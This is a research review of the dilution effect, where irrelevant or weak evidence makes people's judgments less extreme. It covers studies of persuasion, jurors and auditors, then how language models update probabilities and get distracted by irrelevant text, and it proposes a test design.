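In an experiment Petty and Cacioppo published in 1984, nine specious arguments persuaded some readers more than three strong ones. Students read about a proposal to require students at their university to pass a comprehensive exam. One of the strong arguments was that the university would receive the highest rating from a national accrediting board, while one of the specious arguments compared testing only graduate students to racial discrimination.

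Students who believed that the exams would begin the following year had a reason to read carefully, and the three strong arguments persuaded them more than the nine specious ones did. The result was reversed among students who believed that the exams were ten years away.

Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest why people might judge a message by the number of its arguments rather than their quality. People may have noticed that convincing messages tend to be longer and more detailed than unconvincing ones. If so, someone who does not want to examine each argument can treat length as a rough sign of strength. This shortcut is reasonable enough when nobody is trying to exploit it, but a persuader can exploit it by supplying more arguments.

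Petty and Cacioppo's main comparison does not test for dilution, because the long message did not contain the strong arguments. According to Weaver and colleagues, Petty and Cacioppo tested for it in a pilot study, as did Friedrich and others in 1996. Both found that three strong arguments were sometimes more persuasive alone than with three specious ones added. A specious argument also gives readers a good reason to doubt the rest, since someone who makes an absurd comparison with racial discrimination may be wrong about the accrediting board too. A campaign that mentions better-smelling clothes does not lose credibility this way, because they are a real benefit of quitting smoking.

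What counts as a "strong" argument in this research is also disputed. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting that Petty and Cacioppo's materials do not separate how well an argument supports its conclusion from how desirable the promised outcome is. For example, the highest possible rating from an accrediting board appeals to a student whether or not the exams would lead to it. Careful readers may therefore have responded partly to more desirable outcomes.

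One of the top-ten studies connects the two lines of research. People who wanted to be fit read either ten reasons to exercise or the best three, then rated how likely they were to exercise. Ratings among those who enjoy thinking hard were 5.0 after three reasons and 3.7 after ten, while ratings among the others were 4.2 after three and 4.6 after ten, though the second difference could easily be due to chance. This analysis included only 54 people, so the pattern needs a larger test.

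Adding arguments is therefore likely to help when the audience is not paying much attention, or when the new arguments are about as strong as the existing ones. It is likely to hurt when an attentive audience forms one overall impression from arguments of mixed strength. An audience that checks each argument separately and adds up the results should become slightly more confident after hearing a true but minor point.

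### Jurors and the rules of evidence

Lawyers address an audience that is supposed to pay attention. In a 1998 mock-jury experiment, participants read about a criminal case with or without irrelevant information about the defendant's character. The irrelevant information changed how they felt about the defendant but did not dilute their judgments of guilt. The researchers gave no midpoint on their scale, whereas Tetlock and Boettger had told participants which answer was neutral.

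This case also contained more diagnostic evidence than those in earlier dilution studies. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the amount of diagnostic evidence and found dilution only when there was little. Averaging partly explains this. In the earlier example, adding an irrelevant item to one strong item lowered the judgment from 76.7 to 70. With five strong items, the same addition would have lowered it only from 86.4 to 83.3. A small experiment could easily miss a three-point drop, so the result does not show that large amounts of diagnostic evidence make jurors immune to dilution. A real trial usually has far more evidence than a short written case, but it can also have far more irrelevant detail.

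American federal courts try to remove irrelevant detail before jurors hear it. Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and that fact matters to the case. Evidence meets the first condition if its likelihood ratio differs from 1. Rule 402 makes irrelevant evidence inadmissible, the approach that worked in Kemmelmeier's experiments.

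The threshold in Rule 401 is deliberately low. The official notes to the rule quote "a brick is not a wall", meaning that one item does not have to prove a case by itself. This assumes that jurors will add evidence together. If they average it instead, a weak item could make a strong case less convincing.

Rule 403 also allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers substantially outweigh its value as proof. These dangers include unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, wasting time and needlessly repeating other evidence. A judge could use the rule to stop a defence lawyer from burying the prosecution's case under marginal details. But the word "substantially" makes evidence harder to exclude, and judges usually wait for one side to object. If a prosecutor weakens a strong case by adding minor points, the defence has no reason to object.

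### Auditors

Auditors decide whether a company's accounts are reliable, and much of their information comes from the company itself. No judge filters what they read, so a company that wants to hide fraud could supply facts that are true and reassuring but irrelevant.

*Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment* (Hackenbrack, 1992) brought the dilution effect into auditing research. Auditors judged how much new information changed a company's exposure to fraud, and they saw a smaller change when irrelevant facts accompanied the relevant ones. Irrelevant facts that were flattering or unflattering to the company diluted more than neutral ones when the relevant facts pointed to a higher risk, but the type of irrelevant fact made no difference when the relevant facts pointed to a lower risk.

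*A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments* (Perry, 2015) reviews several later experiments that found the same basic effect. In 1997, Glover had auditors judge the risk of error in the money customers owed a company, first from short descriptions and then from a long one that added irrelevant details to the facts in a short one. The auditors' judgments became more moderate, but less so under time pressure, perhaps because they had no time to look for meaning in the extra details. Accountability did not increase dilution in Glover's experiment or in another by Hoffman and Patton, which is a further reason to doubt Tetlock and Boettger's finding that it does.

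In Perry's own questionnaire, which 149 accounting professionals completed, irrelevant information also diluted judgments in both directions. It lowered assessments of high-risk clients and raised assessments of low-risk ones. A heavier workload and reminders of the official auditing standards had no consistent effect.

It is unclear whether experience protects auditors from the influence of irrelevant information. In a 1999 experiment by Shelton, irrelevant facts moderated less senior auditors' judgments about whether a company could stay in business, but did not significantly change those of managers and partners. *The Effect of Nondiagnostic Information on Internal Auditor Skepticism* (Giordano, 2023) found that irrelevant information affected internal auditors, who work for the company they examine, regardless of experience or professional certification. The two groups do different jobs,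 so both results could be right.

Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017), in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, tried to reduce dilution by changing how auditors express risk. Some participants expressed it as probabilities and others as frequencies, meaning counts of how many similar companies would have committed fraud. The main analysis included 108 graduate auditing students in Norway, 70 of whom were practising auditors. Participants judged the likelihood of fraud after three diagnostic facts, then again after three irrelevant ones.

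Favourable irrelevant facts lowered the judged probability of fraud by an average of 25 percentage points, but by only 8 points among participants who used frequencies. The researchers suggest that frequencies are easier to reason with, which leaves people more attention for sorting relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

This error can move people towards the truth or away from it, depending on whether their first judgment was right. The story gave a 1% base rate of fraud, and the researchers calculated a correct probability of about 8%. Participants who used probabilities first answered around 60% on average, so the favourable facts may have moved them closer to the truth for a bad reason. But the 8% figure leaves out the three diagnostic facts, so the true answer should be higher, by an unknown amount. Using frequencies also brought first judgments closer to the calculated figure, which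 is a clearer benefit than the reduction in dilution.

Even experts disagreed about which facts were irrelevant. Seven audit managers classified the facts beforehand. Four of them thought it was a sign of fraud if a company defended improper accounting by saying the amounts were too small to matter, and three did not. Only 63 participants classified every fact as the researchers did. Among them, frequencies no longer clearly reduced the movement towards a lower or higher risk, though they still reduced the overall size of the changes. Eilifsen and colleagues then ran a second experiment with more obviously irrelevant facts, and frequencies again reduced dilution when those facts were favourable.

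All these auditors were judging invented companies. In *A cognitive footprint in archival data*, Waller and Zimbelman (2003) looked for dilution in data from the field. Such data can include judgments that auditors made at work, when a mistake could lose them a client or lead to a lawsuit. But irrelevant facts are not randomly distributed among real companies. A company with more information on file may differ from others in ways that justify a more moderate assessment, so field data cannot isolate dilution as cleanly as an experiment can.

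*The Effects of Irrelevant Information and Minor Errors in Client Documents* (Lynch, 2017) used a more realistic laboratory task than earlier experiments, which had mostly described a client's situation in words. In the study, 97 public accountants reviewed documents like those a client would produce, some of which contained irrelevant information or trivial errors. Irrelevant information did not change how likely they thought the accounts were to be wrong, so there was no dilution, but it did lead them to check a larger sample of the client's records. Auditors who can ask for more evidence may respond to a cluttered file by doing more work, and a company that pads its documents to hide a problem could face a closer inspection.

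## How language models combine strong and weak evidence

No published study appears to have given current language models the classic dilution test, which adds irrelevant facts to strong evidence. Some studies of how models update probabilities come close. A few include uninformative text, and one measures how much of an earlier belief a model keeps after reading something new.

### Text that carries no information

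In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, questions about science, trivia and arithmetic, and had them state their confidence in their answers. Adding a passage written for a different question lowered average confidence in five of six comparisons. On science questions, it fell from 85.1% to 71.4% for GPT-3.5 and from 92.5% to 86.1% for GPT-4o.

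The drop in confidence resembles dilution if we treat what the models learned in training as the strong evidence. But accuracy also fell in all six comparisons, so the drop was partly justified. The irrelevant passage replaced a useful one, so the experiment does not show how a model would respond to both. Contradictions are a real reason for doubt, but when Kim and colleagues added sentences contradicting a useful passage, average confidence on science and trivia questions changed by less than one percentage point.

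In a medical study, the strong evidence stayed in place. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) used hospital records to test Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. The model first estimated the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. In 4,545 cases, the researchers then gave it new information along with its previous estimate.

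| New information | Average change in estimated risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Breathing much worse | +45.2 |
| Breathing slightly worse | +16.4 |
| Breathing slightly better | −11.7 |
| Breathing much better | −25.6 |
| The earlier measurements repeated | 0.7 in either direction |
| A statement that there were no new measurements | 0 |

The last two rows count against the idea that any extra text weakens a model's belief. However, the prompt included the previous estimate as a number, so the model could have repeated it. A statement that nothing is new is also an easy test. In the theft investigation by Albertazzi and colleagues, such a statement affected people much less than an irrelevant clue did. A closer test of irrelevant evidence for Qwen3-8B would add a useless fact about the patient, such as the colour of their coat.

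In a study of coin tosses, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Same Answer, Different Future*) changed what some models predicted by altering the numbers inside the model as it read a record of tosses, a technique called steering. In two small models, sixteen new tosses undid the change, while a neutral passage of the same length about a town library left it in place. So the extra text alone did not erase the belief, though the belief came from steering rather than from evidence.

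In a larger study, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the probability of a biological hypothesis, for example that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. They showed the models up to 16 real scientific results, including some unrelated to the hypothesis, and asked for a new estimate after each one. They measured the changes in decibans, a logarithmic unit of evidence. On average, supporting results raised the estimates, opposing results lowered them and inconclusive results had little effect.

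That average could hide dilution. If inconclusive results pulled every estimate towards 50%, they would lower the high estimates and raise the low ones, and the two effects would largely cancel. Igoe and colleagues have released the models' predictions, so other researchers could measure the effect on high and low estimates separately. They would have to allow for random variation, because an estimate that is high by chance will tend to fall afterwards, whatever the model reads in between.

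Extra text can also make a model more confident. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), the same partly finished solutions received higher confidence scores, on average, when the prompt included extra context. Confidence in a partial solution is not the same as belief in a hypothesis, but the finding is another reason not to assume that clutter always makes models less sure.

### How much of an earlier belief survives

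Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give a formula for how a model combines a new message with what it already believed. Suppose a model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. The model may already have given 137 some probability, since it is an easy mistake to make, and the report increases that probability. The formula is:

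final margin = (1 + a) × prior margin + evidence tilt

Here, a margin is the log-odds of the reported answer against the correct one. The prior margin is its value before the report, and the evidence tilt is the amount the report adds. Bayes' rule requires the weight on the prior margin, 1 + a, to be 1, because new evidence adds to the existing log-odds without shrinking them. A model with a weight below 1 discounts its prior margin.

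To measure how much weight a model gives its initial beliefs, Kawada and Kellis recorded the probability it gave to various wrong answers before it saw any report. They then reported each answer to the model and recorded the probabilities again. If one wrong answer starts one unit of log-odds ahead of another, and the two reports are equally strong evidence, its lead should still be one unit afterward. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, the lead shrank to between 0.20 and 0.65 of a unit. It was smaller when the report appeared to come from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it appeared to come from a user (0.30 to 0.85).

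A weight below 1 could cause dilution without any averaging. Suppose a model is 90% sure of a hypothesis and then reads an irrelevant fact, which has an evidence tilt of zero. With a weight of 0.5, the odds fall from 9 to its square root, 3, and the probability falls to 75%. Weights of 0.20 and 0.65 would give 61% and 81%. With a weight of 0.5, even a weakly supporting fact, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would lower the probability from 90% to 82%, and only a fact with a ratio above 3 would raise it.

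These percentages are inferred from the formula, and Kawada and Kellis did not measure them. The messages in their experiments contained proposed answers to the problem, so a model might not revise its belief at all in response to an irrelevant fact, which contains no answer. The nine models are also much smaller than the strongest current ones, with at most 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

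Some of the discount may be reasonable. When different wrong answers are compared, a model that follows Bayes' rule has a weight of 1 only if the source is equally likely to make each mistake. But people and calculators make some mistakes more often than others. If 137 is a common mistake, a report of 137 is weaker evidence for 137 than a report of a rarer mistake would be for that number. So if a model treats the source as prone to the same mistakes as itself, Bayes' rule implies a smaller push toward the wrong answers the model already favoured, and therefore a measured weight below 1.

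The formula also implies that the discount applies again with every message. After two messages, a weight of 0.5 on the original belief becomes 0.25, so a belief of 90% would fall to 63% if both messages were irrelevant. As the formula predicts, Kawada and Kellis found that the order of two messages mattered, and that a second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had. The same kind of discount is one explanation for the human bead results.

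### When models add evidence correctly

Many current models can write out intermediate steps before answering, which developers call reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, they gave nearly exact probabilities after up to ten pieces of evidence, at least in problems where a formula gives the answer. On harder problems, models that could also run code identified that no formula would work and calculated the probabilities another way.

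Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether models can combine individually weak pieces of evidence. Each puzzle had a hidden yes-or-no answer and six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, a likelihood ratio of about 1.86. The prompt also gave the numbers that determine how strongly reports from the same source depend on each other. The table shows how much three agreeing reports from one source should count, and the probability they justify starting from 50%.

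| Correlation between a source's reports | Worth in independent reports | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 68.8% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65.0% |

Treating copies as independent reports counts the same evidence several times. Models are commonly told to count each source once to prevent this, but that is bad advice when the reports are independent, because it discards real evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in all 744 puzzles with independent reports, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. That is like going from the exact answer to one that is typically 21 percentage points off.

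The size of this increase shows that both models must have been almost exactly right before they received the instruction, because the rule itself produces an average squared error of 0.044 in these puzzles. They cannot have been averaging the reports, since averaging would never have taken them above 65%. Many of the puzzles also contained contradictory reports that cancelled out, and a model that let these weaken its belief would have made errors there.

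The other two models were less accurate. GPT-6 Luna matched the rule's answer in 165 of the 744 puzzles, though its average squared error fell by 0.014. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction increased the error when the reports were independent and reduced it when they were copies. The results for Opus and Sol therefore do not extend to every current model, or to problems where the model has to judge the odds itself.

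Models can also become too confident. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven downloadable models as evidence arrived over several turns, and the larger ones sometimes made more extreme predictions about a coin than the tosses justified. Igoe and colleagues found that all the models they tested tended to overreact to scientific results. When Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without reasoning, raised its estimate by 10 decibans, the true odds of the hypothesis had risen by only about 1.3. A model that overreacts could still dilute strong evidence, by overreacting to a relevant result and then becoming less confident after an irrelevant one.

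One result looks more like dilution. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged whether to convict a defendant over three rounds of evidence. Their probability of convicting fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, and telling them to follow Bayes' rule did not remove their departures from it. Some fall is correct if the weak evidence pointed to innocence, but if it pointed to guilt, the fall is either dilution or a reasonable inference that the prosecutor had nothing better. The models also reached different conclusions when the same evidence came in a different order, which is hard to justify in either case.

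### Layout, grouping and wording

The same evidence can affect a model very differently depending on how the prompt presents it. This matters for dilution because adding a fact also changes the layout of the text around it.

Li and colleagues studied this with coins of unknown bias. An ideal observer who starts with no view about the coin and sees *k* heads in *n* tosses gives the next toss a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. After 48 heads in 64 tosses this is 74%, and after 6 heads in 8 it is 70%. The predictions are close, but the first is based on eight times as many tosses. If the next sixteen tosses include only four heads, the first prediction should fall to 65% and the second to 42%.

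This difference makes it possible to measure how much evidence a belief is worth to a model. Li and colleagues gave nine models some evidence, followed it with new tosses, and calculated:

weight of the belief = number of new tosses × (effect of the old evidence ÷ effect of the new tosses)

An ideal observer would count 64 tosses as 64, however the prompt describes them. The table gives the range across the nine models, which had 8 billion to 397 billion parameters.

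| How the model received the 64 tosses | What they were worth |
|---|---|
| A record of every toss in order | 20 to 53 |
| A summary of the number of heads and tails | 9 to 151 |
| Either form, after reasoning had written out the counts | 58 to 67 |

If three-quarters of the earlier tosses were heads, a belief with the weight of only 9 tosses would fall to 44% after the sixteen new tosses, while one with the weight of 151 would fall only to 70%. Larger models were no closer to the correct value. Li and colleagues conclude that the models store an answer without the evidence behind it, and recalculate how much weight to give it from the text each time. Reasoning helped because it put the counts into the text, and the models based their answers on those counts even when they were wrong.

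*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) examined how dividing the evidence in a prompt into records, the separate documents that a search system might supply, affects the weight that models give it. The researchers tested four small models on questions with conflicting evidence. Presenting the same 160 words from one source as four records instead of one increased the models' preference for the answer that the text supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four sources into one record reduced the preference for their answer by 9 to 32 points. In seven of eight comparisons, splitting the text had a larger effect than adding supporting material to lengthen a single record from 40 words to 160.

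This looks like adding, with each record counted as separate evidence, but averaging could also explain it if the prompt contains records for the opposite answer, since four supporting records make up a larger share of the average than one. To tell adding from averaging, an experiment would have to add a record weaker than the others. One of Liu and colleagues' checks kept the number of records constant by placing the single full record alongside three empty ones. Some of the difference in that check could therefore come from the empty records weakening the full one.

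The wording of evidence also affects how much it changes a model's answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) gave models everyday situations and then a fact that made a conclusion more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if there is a water festival nearby. The prompt presented each fact either as something the model had learned or as something that "someone said". In 13 of 15 combinations of model and settings, facts presented as hearsay moved the probability of the conclusion by 2.0 to 8.9 points less than facts presented as learned.

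A smaller response to hearsay is sensible, because an unnamed person could be wrong. But in several models, hearsay also moved the probability in the wrong direction more often, so that some supporting facts lowered it. An unreliable source normally makes a fact weaker evidence, not evidence for the other side. These extra errors could be a form of the weak evidence effect, or they could be random variation, which reverses small movements more easily than large ones. All of Jhang's facts favoured one side or the other, so the study did not measure how models respond to neutral facts.

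### Recognising good evidence and using it

People can know that a detail is useless and still let it affect their judgment. Similarly, models can judge evidence to be bad and still use it. When Kawada and Kellis gave models proposed solutions to logic puzzles, the models adopted 93–100% of the solutions they had rejected as invalid when asked about them separately.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured the same gap in scenarios where two sources disagree. They told the model how often each source had been right, then swapped the two track records and measured how much more often the model chose a source's answer when that source had the better record. They also asked the model separately which source was more reliable.

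| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Shift in choices after the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

If nothing else distinguishes the two reports, the one from the more reliable source is always more likely to be right, so the ideal response is a complete reversal. Qwen3.8-27B could almost always identify the more reliable source, but this had no effect on its choices.

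Forced choices are a poor way to detect dilution, because a model can lose confidence in an answer and still choose it. They can also hide the influence of weaker considerations. When Zhang and colleagues varied whether reports came from independent evidence, GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by only 0.7 points, compared with 70.2 points for GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Sol may have ignored independence, or it may have given reliability so much weight that independence rarely changed its choice.

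Zhang and colleagues then tried to close the gap in three Qwen models. They restated the relevant facts, organised the evidence into a structured ledger, and added a rule about how to weigh it. They also tested irrelevant text of matching length, to check that longer prompts alone did not explain the results. In the two 27-billion-parameter models, restating the facts made choices more sensitive to reliability. Adding the weighting rule raised this sensitivity by 39.2 points in one model and 47.2 in the other, compared with the ledger alone. The 9-billion-parameter model did not respond in the same way to reliability, but it became more sensitive to whether reports shared an origin.

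These results are more encouraging than those of Kemmelmeier's experiments on people, in which sorting useful facts from useless ones did not reduce dilution. But learning to use relevant facts is different from learning to ignore irrelevant ones, and a ledger that lists every fact might draw attention to the useless ones. The benefit also seems to depend on giving the model a specific rule. When Zeng and Zhang warned Qwen3-8B that its previous risk estimate might be wrong or out of date, its next estimate moved slightly away from the old one, but the average error increased by 0.4 percentage points.

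### Training models to update

Developers can also train models to handle evidence better. One method, Bayesian teaching, trains a model to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Developers must be able to calculate the correct probability after each piece of evidence, which is possible for puzzles but rarely for real questions.

Igoe and colleagues used a method that requires only the eventual outcome. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on biological hypotheses whose truth they already knew, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. If a hypothesis has a probability *q* of being true and the model states *p*, the average penalty is:

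q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The average penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the model does best by stating the correct probability. An irrelevant result does not change *q*, so a model that moved away from *q* after reading one would have a larger average penalty.

Without reasoning, the model's updates were about eight times too large before training and close to the right size afterwards. Training also made the updates more additive. The effect of showing a supporting and an opposing result together should equal the sum of their separate effects. Igoe and colleagues found that the two differed by 7.5 decibans before training and by less than 1 afterwards.

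A model can make accurate forecasts and still update poorly. Another trained version, which gave its probability as a direct numerical output rather than in words, made the most accurate forecasts of all. But its updates were still more than twice as large as they should have been, and the first results it saw influenced it too much. Training on two areas of biology helped the model choose suitably cautious or confident probabilities in a third, but did not teach it to tell true hypotheses from false ones there. Nobody has yet shown that either training method makes models resistant to irrelevant facts.

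### A direct test

A direct test could use a simple problem with known odds. A parcel is equally likely to have come from the North depot or the South depot. The North depot puts a blue label on 90% of its parcels and the South depot on 10%, and this parcel has a blue label. The probability that it came from the North depot is therefore 90%. The researchers would give a model this evidence with one of five endings:

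| Ending | Example | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | | 90% |
| Irrelevant fact | The parcel contains gloves, like 30% of the parcels from each depot | 90% |
| Weak support | The parcel has string around it, like 60% of North parcels and 40% of South parcels | 93.1% |
| Filler | A sentence about a library, as long as the irrelevant fact | 90% |
| No information | A statement that there is nothing more to report about the parcel | 90% |

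The filler and the statement of no information would help explain any fall in the probability. If they lowered it as much as the gloves did, the model probably discounts earlier beliefs whenever more text arrives. If only the gloves lowered it, the cause would be something about facts that describe the parcel. The weak support would be the most revealing ending, because it should raise the probability, so any fall would be in the wrong direction.

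The test also needs a version in which the parcel has no blue label, so that the probability starts at 10%. Dilution would then raise the estimate. A model that gave lower numbers just because the prompt was longer would appear to show dilution in the first version but not in the second.

Using more weak facts would help distinguish the possible causes. The table compares three rules, using weak facts with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The second rule halves the existing log-odds before adding each new item, as a weight of 0.5 would in Kawada and Kellis's formula. The third takes an average, with the same weights as in the earlier example.

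| Evidence | Bayes' rule | Halving the earlier belief | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong fact | 90% | 90% | 76.7% |
| Strong fact and irrelevant fact | 90% | 75% | 70% |
| Strong fact and weak fact | 93.1% | 81.8% | 72.5% |
| Twelve weak facts | 99.2% | 69.2% | 59.2% |

Both faulty rules produce dilution after one extra fact, so they are hard to distinguish using the second and third rows. The last row is a better test, because only averaging keeps the model's answer below 60%.

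Researchers should put each ending into a fresh prompt, because a model may stay close to its previous answer if that answer is in the prompt. In Zeng and Zhang's study, changing the previous estimate from 10% to 90% raised the next one by 26 points, although the medical evidence was the same. Researchers should also keep the wording of the strong fact fixed, vary the order of the facts, and ask for a single probability. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) found that asking models to attach weights to several estimates increased their error on problems with exact answers by 2.75 points.

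Models that use reasoning would probably solve the parcel problem by applying Bayes' rule, so the researchers should run it with and without reasoning. They should also include descriptions like Robert's, which give no odds to calculate with. For those, they could ask the model in separate prompts which conclusion each fact supports, then check whether its probabilities move in that direction. They could also tell the model either that a computer picked the extra fact at random or that someone arguing for the North depot chose it. Lowering the probability after weak supporting evidence could be reasonable only in the second case.

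## What irrelevant text does to a language model's answers

Researchers have studied distraction in language models far more than dilution. Distraction occurs when irrelevant text makes a model get a question wrong. Experimenters measure it by adding such text to questions with known answers and counting the extra mistakes. Dilution concerns how far a judgment moves towards neutral, and either effect can occur without the other. In the parcel problem, a model whose probability for the North depot fell from 90% to 60% after it read about the gloves would show severe dilution but still name the right depot. A model that includes an irrelevant number in a sum can get the answer wrong and be no less confident.

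### Related and unrelated text

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to grade-school maths problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The extra sentence compares Jessica's age with that of Claire's father twenty years ago. The answer is 24 with or without it. OpenAI's Codex model, writing out its steps, solved 95.0% of the original problems but 72.4% of the altered ones.

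That drop probably overstates the harm. Shi and colleagues chose 100 original problems that at least one of their methods had already solved, but Codex solved only about 60% of ordinary problems of this kind. Some of the earlier successes were presumably lucky, so even harmless rewording would have turned a few into failures. Comparing different kinds of irrelevant sentence avoids this bias. Codex solved 80.7% of the problems when the sentence was off topic, such as one about someone's shoe size, and 63.1% when it was on topic.

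Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, found a similar pattern with passages like those a search engine might return. For one question, about where the basketball player Julius Erving was born, the passages hinted at the wrong answer, Baltimore. An unrelated passage described another man's home in Baltimore, while a related one described a game Erving played there. Across one set of questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to the wrong answer 5.5% of the time after an unrelated passage and 22.5% after a related one. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 8.2% and 15.0%.

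Related text can also help. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, had to complete the phrase "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Its top answers included "love" and "football". When a sentence about the primary language of Russia came before the phrase, its top answers included "Spanish".

Models can be distracted by a sentence they can identify as irrelevant. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models*, asked a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out the irrelevant sentence in each of a set of maths problems, and it succeeded 73–75% of the time. Among the problems that the model solved in their original form but got wrong with the sentence added, it had identified the sentence in 70% or 76%, depending on the prompt used for solving them. These rates are about the same as the overall rate, so being able to identify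 the sentence gave the model almost no protection against being distracted by it.

This resembles Meyvis and Janiszewski's finding that irrelevant details influence buyers who have acknowledged that the details are irrelevant. The model's error is easier to explain, because it identified the irrelevant sentence in a separate prompt, and the prompt containing the problem had no instruction to check for irrelevant information.

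### Models that reason before answering

Newer models that reason at length have more opportunity to make that check. They are more accurate overall, but irrelevant text still causes many of them to make mistakes.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models from 2025 on eleven sets of questions and tasks. They added a random document, a random chat history, or text that another model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the seven on the original questions.

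| Added text | Average of all eleven tests | Competition maths | Questions that draw on several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 87.7 | 84.0 |
| Random document | 70.8 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Random chat history | 62.5 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| Look-alike text | 48.0 | 83.2 | 33.0 |

Look-alike text worsened answers the most on average, but it barely affected competition maths. In maths, a model can often check whether a statement helps with the solution. When a question depends on documents, the model has to select which ones to rely on, and a convincing look-alike may act as false evidence rather than irrelevant text.

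Lee and colleagues report losses of up to 80%, but this figure depends on how they averaged the scores. They used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The small model with the 80% loss fell from 10.2 to 0.8 on a customer-service test, while its ordinary average across the eleven tests fell by about 45%. Their claim that random text alone can make models behave badly also needs correcting. They cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on a test of social bias, but in their results this happened with look-alike text. With random documents, the score was 90.0.

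More recent models have the same weakness. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without a passage that looked relevant but was not needed. Without the passage, the models answered 58.7% of the problems correctly. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Asking the models to explain their answers raised accuracy by about six points but did not make the passage less harmful.

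Akimitsu concludes that reasoning does not protect models against irrelevant text. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points, and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the reasoning models started from 66.5% and the others from 44.3%, so their relative losses were 17% and 31%. Only five models had no reasoning mode, so neither comparison is conclusive.

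Someone who checked only whether an explanation was coherent would miss most of the errors that the irrelevant passage added. A separate model rated the final answer as following from the stated reasoning about 86% of the time without the passage and 85% with it.

Reasoning might even give irrelevant details more influence. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that image-interpreting models trained to reason generally mentioned irrelevant visual details more often than the models they were built from, including in answers they got wrong. But longer answers have more room to mention anything, so this does not prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

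In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) found much less distraction in simple logic puzzles. Sixteen downloadable models had to follow a chain of four rules mixed with up to 128 irrelevant ones. Nine stayed at or above 95% accuracy throughout, and most of the others fell below that only with 128 irrelevant rules. Models trained to reason were not consistently better. One, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules.

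The puzzles were an easy test in two ways. The rules used meaningless labels, so an irrelevant rule's subject could not make it seem relevant. The correct answer was also always "True", so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. The seven models without reasoning training may have benefited from this, because in another set of puzzles, where the rules contradicted each other and the correct response was "Indeterminate", they usually still answered "True" and scored almost zero.

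### Signs of lower confidence

A few of these experiments also recorded something closer to dilution. Wu and colleagues let models answer "I'm not sure". After one unrelated passage, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose this answer for 72.3% of the questions in one set, even though it had previously answered them from memory. GPT-4 Turbo did so for only 9.0%. The change in GPT-3.5 Turbo looks like a shift toward neutral answers, but the researchers had collected the original answers in a different format, so some of the shift may have come from offering "I'm not sure" as an option.

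Lee and colleagues measured how widely models spread their probabilities over possible next words, a rough indicator of uncertainty. The spread grew steadily as they increased the number of look-alike passages from zero to ten. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, irrelevant or random text slightly lowered the correct answer's score in all but one of the models tested. Both results are compatible with dilution, but look-alike passages also made models less accurate, so some loss of confidence was appropriate.

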